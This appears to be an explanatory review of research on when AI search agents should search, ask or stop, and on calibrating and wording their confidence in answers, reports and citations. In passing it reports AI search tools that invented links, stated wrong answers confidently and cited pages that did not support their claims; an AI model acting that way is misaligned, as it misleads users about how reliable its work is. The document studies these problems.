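Asking a person takes up their time, but a failed search makes the next one less promising. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* calculates when an agent with nothing else to do should switch from searching to asking. In its example, there is a 60% chance that the information is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. A search costs 0.1, and each period of delay and each answer from the person cost 1. The person is available half the time. The best moment to ask depends on the cost of interrupting them:

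| Cost of interrupting | When to ask |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | At once |
| 3 | After one failed search |
| 8 | After three |
| 60 | After six |

After asking, the agent should keep searching until the person becomes available or five searches have failed. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. In the model, a successful search always gives correct information and the agent recognizes it, but a web search agent often can't be sure of either.

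### Predicting the gain

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated and still not show which questions would benefit from more searching. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) ran agents repeatedly from the same starting point, sometimes making them answer at once and sometimes allowing up to three more searches. On 400 questions that each required several facts, allowing more searches raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6% and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. At $1 per million tokens, the extra tokens cost about 0.6 cents per question, so searching pays on average if a right answer is worth more than about 14 cents.

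On a larger set of 1,632 questions, search raised the chance of success by 5.7 points on average, but the effect varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points. A model forecast the agent's chance of success with and without more searching. Rescaling these forecasts using past results lowered their Brier score from 0.237 to 0.180, compared with 0.215 for always forecasting the average success rates. But nearly all of the improvement over the average came from predicting which questions were hard. None of the methods explained more than 2% of the variation in how much search helped, and training on up to 1,100 questions made little difference.

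Better predictions would be useful. With a right answer valued at 20 cents, a rule given free trial runs of both options scored 2.49 points higher than the best fixed policy, though a real agent would have to pay for those runs. On this scale, one right answer is worth 100 points.

Unnecessary searches can also make answers worse. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested Search-R1 on 200 questions, and 27.3% of its searches came when it could already have answered correctly. On ten questions, it had the right answer but ended with a wrong one after searching further. Stopping at the ideal moment would have raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%, but finding that moment required the answer key.

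### Agents that ignore their own judgment

Agents may keep searching even when they recognize that their searches aren't working. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replaced search results with paragraphs about unrelated questions. Agents whose judgments they recorded called these results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right using what it remembered from training.

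A limit enforced by the software running the agent worked more reliably than instructions. When told their budget, the smaller models waited until their last action to answer. Doubling the budget from eight actions to 16 doubled their searches on a failing source without making them more accurate. When the software allowed only a final answer after five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, averaged over six patterns of failing and working searches. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 already stopped partly in response to the evidence, and its gain of about 2 points from the limit could be due to chance. The limit of five suited a test in which sources recovered after at most three failures, and real search engines may need a different one.

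### BrowseConf's retries

*BrowseConf* also leaves the decision to software, but uses the agent's stated confidence in its final answer:

1. Run the agent once on 500 questions from a separate data set, SailorFog-QA, and record its confidence and whether it was right.
2. Choose the lowest threshold above which answers are more accurate than average by a set proportion. If 30% of all answers are right and the required improvement is 20%, at least 36% of answers above the threshold must be right.
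3. On a new question, accept the first answer if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise start again from scratch.
4. After ten attempts without success, return the answer with the highest confidence.

One variant gives each new attempt a summary of earlier work. Another lists the earlier answers as incorrect and prompts the agent for a different one. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

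| Method | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% (1) | 29.5% (1) |
| Majority vote | 47.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2% (10) | 38.7% (10) |
| Retry from scratch | 52.1% (3.76) | 41.3% (5.67) |
| Retry with a summary | 48.7% (3.31) | 40.1% (5.55) |
| Retry with earlier answers ruled out | 54.5% (3.87) | 41.8% (5.72) |

For gpt-oss-120b, retrying from scratch was about as accurate as the weighted vote and took less than half as many attempts. Compared with a single attempt, each additional right answer took about 15 extra attempts with retries and 66 with a majority vote. Retrying is therefore worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than 15 attempts.

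Ruling out earlier answers is risky because some of them are right. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V3.1 was right on 51.1% of first attempts. Retrying from scratch raised this to 59.2%, but retrying with earlier answers ruled out raised it to only 54.3%. Summaries of earlier attempts can instead make the agent more confident in a mistake.

Some of *BrowseConf*'s improvement may come from retrying attempts that ran out of room for text before producing an answer, rather than from using confidence. *Glasseek* restarts its agent only when the agent runs out of turns without answering, and this alone raised BrowseComp accuracy from 54.5% to 61.6%. *BrowseConf* doesn't report how much of its improvement came from such retries.

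The method works even when confidence is badly inflated, because it depends only on how well confidence ranks the answers. But the threshold doesn't indicate whether another attempt would help. gpt-oss-120b got 29.7% of the BrowseComp questions wrong in all ten attempts, so any retries on those questions were wasted.

*AREX* (2026), a newer agent, adds a choice between continuing and starting over when its confidence is below the threshold. If it judges its work so far worth keeping, it investigates the unresolved points. Otherwise, it discards everything and begins again. Like *BrowseConf*, it returns the answer it is most confident in if none reaches the threshold.

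### Why the winning confidence is too high

An agent that is calibrated on single attempts can become overconfident if it retries until it is confident. Suppose it faces 100 questions, half of them easy. It answers the easy ones with 75% confidence and gets 45 of the 50 right. It always gets the hard ones wrong. On 80% of attempts at a hard question, it recognizes this and states 0% confidence, but on the other 20%, a misleading page leads it to state 75%. With one attempt per question, it states 75% on about 60 answers and gets 45 of those right, so it is calibrated. If it retries each hard question until it states 75%, it ends up stating 75% on all 100 answers but still gets only 45 right.

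With one attempt per question, the agent states 75% on 60 questions and is right on 45, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it can retry up to ten times until it reaches 75%, it will be misled at least once on about 45 of the 50 hard questions. It then states 75% on about 95 questions but is still right on only 45, a little under half. Unlike in this example, real retries find some right answers, but they also give the agent more chances to be confidently wrong.

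Picking the highest of several numbers causes the same problem. Suppose all the numbers estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If each estimate is right on average but typically off by 10 points, the highest of four is about 10 points too high on average, and the highest of ten about 15 (*Decision System Engineering*, 2026). The effect is smaller when some attempts really are better than others, because only the part of the variation that is noise inflates the highest number, according to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. If the stated numbers vary by 10 points and half of that variance is real, the highest of ten is about 8 points too high.

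A developer can correct the final confidence by running the whole procedure on past questions and rescaling the confidence it returns. A correction learned from single attempts would miss the effect of repeated attempts. The correction should also account for the number of attempts, because an answer accepted on the ninth try is probably less reliable than one accepted on the first with the same confidence.

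### Giving the agent the numbers

*Calibrate-Then-Act*, the method of Ding and colleagues, leaves the decision to the agent but supplies the numbers it needs. The agent can answer a question about an obscure fact from memory or first retrieve documents once. Retrieval multiplies the reward for a right answer by a discount *γ*, so the agent should retrieve if

*γ* × chance of being right after retrieval > chance of being right now

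Suppose a discount of 0.5 halves the value of a correct answer after retrieval, and the agent has a 58% chance of answering correctly if it retrieves. It should then retrieve when its confidence in answering from memory is below 29%. The prompt includes the discount and both probabilities, after isotonic regression has corrected the agent's confidence from memory.

| Method | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
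|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent decides, without the estimated confidence | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Letting the agent decide helped much more than giving it corrected confidence, which added only 0.010 to the reward. With 1,000 questions, a difference this small could be due to chance. The corrected confidence did make the agent respond more to the penalty for retrieval, retrieving more often when the penalty was low. But with a single estimate of success after retrieval, the agent couldn't identify the questions that retrieval would help most.

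Qwen3-8B can work out whether to keep searching when it has all the probabilities, but it needs to reason before acting. In a game with a prize in one of three boxes, the agent could guess a box or accept a penalty to check one first. It followed the best strategy in 94% of games when told each box's chance of holding the prize, and in 23% when not told. With reasoning switched off, it followed the best strategy in only 20% of games, even when told the chances.

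An agent can do worse with false confidence than with no confidence estimates at all. In a third task, an agent had to read data files and could test its guesses about their format, with a penalty for each test. Its average reward was 0.269 with learned estimates of the format, 0.251 with equal probabilities for every option, and 0.203 with estimates that were confidently wrong.

### Training agents to search less

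Training can also teach an agent when searching is unnecessary. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent rewarded only for right answers soon searched on almost every question. By the end of training, about half its searches came after it already had enough evidence. A fixed penalty per search made the agent avoid necessary searches as well as unnecessary ones, and its training collapsed.

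SAAS instead bases the penalty on what the agent can currently do. During training, the agent attempts each question several times with search and several times without:

- If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search on that question costs reward.
- If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty covers only searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt needed.
- In all other cases, searching is free.

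The penalty applies only to fully correct answers and starts only after accuracy has stopped improving. Without that delay, a 3B agent's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%.

The table gives averages over seven sets of questions. HiPRAG is another method that discourages needless searches.

| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B searches per question | 7B accuracy | 7B searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
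| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

The 3B SAAS agent was more accurate than the others and searched less. The 7B agent was 1.1 points less accurate than HiPRAG but made 1.22 fewer searches per question, which is a good trade unless one more right answer is worth more than about 110 searches. It still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered from memory, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1.

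Tang and colleagues' results show that agents can learn when to search, but not that agents can accurately estimate how likely they are to be right, because the study didn't measure stated confidence. SAAS also counts a search as wasted if it only confirms a remembered answer, but that search may be useful to a user who needs a source or to an agent that answers only above 75% confidence.

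## How should uncertainty be expressed in words and in long reports?

Most people who use a search agent never see a confidence number. They judge how sure the agent is from words such as "probably", from the length of the answer, and from the links beside it. An agent with well-calibrated confidence can still mislead readers if its wording suggests a different level of confidence. In a long report, it also has to show which of its claims are doubtful.

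### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to be as sure of a claim as the evidence and careful reasoning justify, even when official bodies disagree, and to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also counts deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty when they are meant to avoid controversy, so Claude can't meet the standard by hedging everything.

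OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks models to communicate uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more explicitly when a mistake could do serious harm. It ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a right answer given confidently
2. a right answer with a hedge
3. no answer
4. a wrong answer with a hedge
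5. a wrong answer given confidently

This order doesn't determine when a model should hedge. The points in the earlier example of a labeled guess follow this order, and they made hedging the best choice between 50% and 83% confidence. But if a hedged answer earned 0.2 points when right and lost 0.9 when wrong, while a confident one earned 1 when right and lost 1 when wrong, the order would be the same and hedging would never be the best choice.

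By default, OpenAI's models should use conversational language and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. Suggested phrases include "I think", "It might be" and "If my sources are correct". The model should give round numbers or ranges for quantities it is unsure of. For example, it may say that "over 100" species of large animals are extinct, but not "127".

One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard this is for a search agent. The user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the approved answer, the model looks it up and gives "approximately 6,972,807", from a website's version of United Nations data. The disapproved answer gives 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, and is disapproved because that figure is probably out of date. The two figures differ by 14%, far more than a few years' growth would explain. An answer such as "about 6.1 million in the 2022 census, though UN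 estimates are closer to 7 million" would tell the user much more about the uncertainty than putting "approximately" before a seven-digit number.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, not a description of how current models behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

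### From words to numbers

A phrase such as "probably" helps a reader only if the reader and the agent attach similar probabilities to it. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent tried to fix such probabilities for the CIA in the 1960s. The Actuary's *Communicating Uncertainty* gives his scale as follows:

| Phrase | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
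| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances are about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

If everyone used this scale, replacing numbers with words would lose little accuracy. The rescaled agent from the 100-answer example states 60%, 40% and 10%. In Kent's terms, 60% becomes "chances are about even" and 10% becomes "almost certainly not", while 40% lies on the border between two phrases. Readers who convert the agent's words back to the central values get a Brier score of 0.202 whichever phrase it uses for 40%, compared with 0.195 from the original numbers.

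The larger problem is that readers interpret the same phrase differently. Belém, Kelly and colleagues point out in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* that people agree fairly well on average about what such phrases mean. But an average can hide wide differences between individuals. Suppose an agent says "probably" for answers that are right 75% of the time. A reader who takes the word to mean 65% will be 10 points underconfident, and one who takes it to mean 85% will be 10 points overconfident. No choice of phrase can fix both errors, but "75%" would. OpenAI's conversational phrases are even vaguer. "I think" could introduce an answer with a 40% or an 80% chance of being right.

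Numbers can also mislead, because they look as though someone has tested them. If an agent is right 60% of the time when it states 95% confidence, "I think" misleads less than "95%". The case for showing percentages is therefore strongest when the developer has checked them against past results.

### Whose uncertainty should the words match?

An agent's wording can match its own confidence or how often it is right. Anthropic asks for both, but an overconfident agent can't satisfy both.

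Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, studied the match with the agent's own confidence, which they call faithfulness. If a model is equally likely to give two contradictory answers to a question, for example, it should hedge whichever one it gives. Their measure compares two quantities for each assertion in a reply. One is decisiveness, the probability that someone would assign to the assertion after reading only the reply. The other is the model's intrinsic confidence, estimated from how consistently it makes the same assertion when asked repeatedly. For a reply with *n* assertions,

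faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Hedging too much or too little lowers the score. Models from 2024 scored poorly and often stated an answer decisively when they would have given a different one on another try.

A faithful reply can still be badly miscalibrated. In the poem example, the agent might give the same title in 95% of its runs because they all find the same incomplete fan site, although the title has only a 67% chance of being right. Here is how two wordings compare, with Kent's central values as their decisiveness:

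| Wording | Decisiveness | Faithfulness | Distance from true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certainly" | 93% | 0.98 | 26 points |
| "Probably" | 75% | 0.80 | 8 points |

The more faithful wording misleads the reader more. If a developer rescales an agent's confidence and then chooses words to fit, the wording becomes less faithful but more accurate. That is an improvement for someone who wants the title of the poem. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know what the model itself has concluded, such as a researcher looking for signs of deception.

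The conflict disappears if the agent's own confidence is accurate. The agent then only has to learn which phrase goes with which probability, which seems fairly easy to teach. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) describes training models on their own answers, with added phrases that matched their measured confidence. After training, the models' phrases were well calibrated, particularly in single-claim answers.

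An agent can express uncertainty by making a less specific claim instead of adding a hedge. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme) treats a hedged answer as a set of possible answers and rewrites the claim until it is vague enough to be reliable. If the agent's first candidate for the poem has a 67% chance of being right and its second has 25%, "one of these two titles" has a 92% chance. An editor who must print one title still has to choose, but knows which two to check. The approach is especially suited to dates and quantities, since a reader often needs only an answer like "in the 1980s".

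### Scoring text by what readers believe

Measuring decisiveness one assertion at a time misses much of what a long text conveys, because a reader may combine several sentences or notice that the only source is a fan site. In 2024, Band, Li and colleagues proposed a broader test in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a text linguistically calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They also trained a model to write such texts. A language model simulating a reader read each text and gave probabilities for the answers to a question, and the writing model earned more reward when those probabilities were accurate.

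The poem example shows how the scoring works. Suppose the candidate title has a 67% chance of being right, and three versions of a report lead readers to different forecasts:

| What the report contains | Readers' forecast for the title | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The title, stated as fact | 95% | 0.30 |
| The title, with a note that the list of books is unconfirmed | 70% | 0.22 |
| No title | 10% | 0.55 |

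The hedged report scores best. The report without a title scores worst because it leaves out useful evidence, even though it contains no false statement. Scoring reports by readers' forecasts therefore discourages both bluffing and evasion, while a simple count of false claims can't discourage both.

The result depends on who reads the text and which questions they answer. A report may leave readers well informed about the poet but badly overconfident about the order of the books, and only a question about the order would reveal it. A simulated reader is also a risky substitute for people. If it can answer the question without the text, it may forecast well however misleading the text is. Belém and colleagues found that whether a statement was true affected models' interpretations of uncertainty phrases more than it affected people's. Good results with a simulated reader therefore need to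 be confirmed with human readers.

### What readers infer

In experiments, people tend to trust AI answers too much when the wording doesn't signal uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had participants read models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, participants' estimates moved closer to that confidence and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

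The effect of length is a particular concern for agents that write research reports, because these reports may run to thousands of words even when the evidence is thin.

First-person hedges can reduce excess trust in AI answers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, recommends first-person phrases based on this work, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's users.

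Visible marks of confidence may not work as intended. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral ran a randomized experiment on a representative US sample. Highlighting that showed the system's confidence made people less willing to trust and share its answers, whether that confidence was high or low. Readers seem to have taken any mention of confidence as a warning, since high confidence should have raised their trust if they were using the marks as information.

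Lowering people's trust is an improvement only if they lose trust mainly in wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' experiment is therefore more informative than a survey of trust, because it also measured how often people reached the right answer. But participants in these studies judged individual answers, and people may react differently to a hedge in the middle of a long report.

### Confidence in the claims of a report

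A single confidence score can't usefully describe a report with fifty claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the report contains 2.5 errors on average and has only an 8% chance of containing none. Reporting 8% confidence would make a fairly reliable report look worthless, and reporting 95% would suggest it has no errors. Readers also couldn't tell from either score where the errors are likely to be.

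To test an agent's confidence in a report, the tester can score each claim separately:

1. Split the report into claims that make sense alone. "It was her tenth" has to become "Book B was the poet's tenth collection".
2. Record the agent's confidence in each claim, then remove the hedge. A checker who leaves the hedge in may mark "Book B may be the tenth collection" as true whatever the facts are.
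3. Check each claim against reliable sources, which need not be the ones the agent cited.
4. Compare confidence with the results, using the same measures as for short answers.

Suppose the agent writes a short report on the poem question, again relying on the fan site's incomplete list:

| Claim | Confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| This poet wrote the work in question 29 | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
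| The poet published 14 collections | 80% | No, 15 | 0.64 |
| Book B is the tenth | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| The thirteenth poem in Book B is "T" | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| "T" is the title the question asks for | 75% | No | 0.5625 |

The average confidence is 85%, two of the five claims are right, and the Brier score is 0.37. All three errors come from one missing book, so they are much weaker evidence of overconfidence than three unrelated errors would be. A test of 1,000 claims, 50 in each of 20 reports, may have little more statistical power than a few dozen separate questions. To calculate confidence intervals, the tester should resample whole reports, not individual claims.

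Easy claims can also distort the score. If the agent added five obvious facts about Korean exams, each right and stated with 99% confidence, its Brier score would fall from 0.37 to 0.18, even though its answer to the question would be just as wrong. The tester can avoid this by scoring the claims that the conclusion depends on separately from the background claims.

Checking the claims is the hardest step. Fadeeva and colleagues found that automatic "false" and "unverifiable" labels are often mistaken, so people have to review them. Some claims will remain unsettled, and leaving them out can make the agent look more accurate than it is. If 32 of 50 claims prove right, 8 prove wrong and 10 can't be settled, then 80% of the settled claims are right, but the true share of all 50 could be from 64% to 84%.

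Some errors are more likely in reports than in short answers. Yu and colleagues describe agents that notice only one side when sources conflict, often that of the first or most prominent source they found. Other agents fill gaps from memory, especially when the user has asked for a fixed structure, such as a table, and the evidence for one part of it is missing. In both cases the resulting text looks the same as well-supported text, so readers can't spot the problem unless the agent marks it.

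OpenAI allows a qualifier either near the doubtful part of a response or at the end, but a warning at the end of a long report that some details may be wrong doesn't tell readers which ones to check. Marking every claim would make the report hard to read, so an agent could mark only the doubtful claims that its conclusions depend on.

### A research agent that scores its claims

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that attaches confidence scores to the claims in its reports. A planner divides the topic into sections, and a researcher module investigates each one by thinking, searching and reading in turn. After each step, a component trained by reinforcement learning updates the confidence score. A writer module then composes the introduction and conclusion. The scores in the published examples are whole numbers such as 3 or 8. The paper treats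 scores above 6 as high confidence and scores below 4 as low.

Yuan and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how sufficiently and consistently the evidence so far supports the current conclusion. It isn't the probability that a claim is true, so a claim copied correctly from a false source could deserve a high score.

Yuan and colleagues tested the researcher module on two sets of questions with known answers. On the hardest part of GPQA, it answered 61.6% correctly, compared with 54.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next best model. On xBench-DeepSearch, a set of difficult search questions, its normalized calibration error was 0.34, the lowest of seven models but only slightly below Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36. An error of 0.34 is still a large gap between confidence and accuracy. They give no accuracy figures for that test, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from better confidence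 estimates and how much from more correct answers.

Yuan and colleagues tested their agent's full reports on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. The benchmark compares each report with a reference report for coverage, insight, readability and how well it follows instructions. The agent scored 34.1 points and came 12th of 20 systems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 48.9. None of the four criteria measures whether the confidence scores are accurate. They conclude that their method increases user trust, but these experiments measured answers and report quality, not how readers responded.

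The evidence on the scores in reports is therefore a case study, about the investment philosophies of Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. According to Yuan and colleagues, the agent consistently gives higher scores to claims backed by objective evidence, such as figures, than to abstract ones. The sample report doesn't fit this description well:

| Claim in the sample report | Score |
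|---|---|
| Duan's style shows simplicity, integrity and concentrated holdings | 8 |
| Apple made up 63.33% of Duan's portfolio in March 2025 | 6 |
| Coca-Cola made up 11.07% of Berkshire Hathaway's portfolio in 2025 | 3 |
| Apple grew to 25.76% of Berkshire Hathaway's portfolio | 3 |

The vaguest of these claims has the highest score. The others are exact figures that anyone could check against a company's filings, and two of them have low scores. Those scores would be right if the agent had found poor sources for the figures, but nobody compared the scores with the facts.

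In one search, the agent also seems to have counted the same evidence twice. Its first search returned a summary line listing Duan's three principles (don't short, don't borrow and don't touch what you don't understand), and its confidence was 3. It then opened that result and its confidence rose to 8, although the page contained only the same line, and rereading it added almost no evidence. The agent later responded more sensibly when it found conflicting advice on diversification, lowering its confidence to 3, and it finished at 7.

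Yuan and colleagues argue that calibration is largely infeasible for open-ended reports because they have no reference answers. That is true of a whole report, such as one on Buffett's philosophy, but many of the individual claims in it do have answers. Checking a few hundred such claims, chosen at random from many reports, would show whether claims with a confidence score of 8 are right more often than those with a score of 3.

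### Citations as a claim of reliability

A link after a sentence implies that a source supports it. In Li and Aral's experiment, even wrong or invented links and citations raised people's trust in AI search. A citation therefore works like a statement of high confidence, without requiring the agent to give a number.

An early test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed that such confidence could mean little. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025). They chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools often guessed instead of declining to answer, and some invented links. The paid versions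 gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones.

ChatGPT was wrong on 67% of the excerpts, hedged only 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged answer was wrong, it gave about 89% of its wrong answers without hedging. The tools tested are long out of date, and naming the source of an excerpt is an unusual task, so the error rates are weak evidence about current agents.

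However, some AI search tools still give right and wrong answers with similar confidence. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) describes tests in which Common Sense, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, found this problem in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in its chat-like AI Mode. Both also treated forum and social media posts as comparable to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research.

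AI search answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. The AI company Oumi analyzed Google's AI Overviews for 4,326 searches on behalf of the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of right answers that the linked pages didn't confirm rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both right and confirmed by their links therefore fell from about 54% of the total to 40%. Because the links often fail to confirm right answers, a failed check is weak evidence of an error. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports Google's objection that the test used a flawed set of questions developed by OpenAI. Errors in the answer key could make the accuracy figures too low, but they don't obviously explain why the links confirmed a smaller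 share of the right answers.

In a larger 2026 study, researchers sent Google 55,393 trending queries between March 13 and April 21 and found AI Overviews on 13.7% of them, and on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, most often because of an omission. An unsupported claim may still be true, so this is not an error rate.

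One claim in nine was unsupported, and an overview contains many claims. If the study split up every overview it found, each had about 13. If failures were also independent, 78% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. Oumi found unsupported facts in about half of the overviews in its sample. The two studies used different searches and methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that readers should expect an unsupported claim in a typical overview.

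Readers can't reliably identify those claims by the quality of the source. The sites that the overviews cited were more credible on average than the other first-page results, but a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim. A reader may be able to infer from a link to a respected medical site that the site is trustworthy, but not that it contains what the sentence attributes to it.
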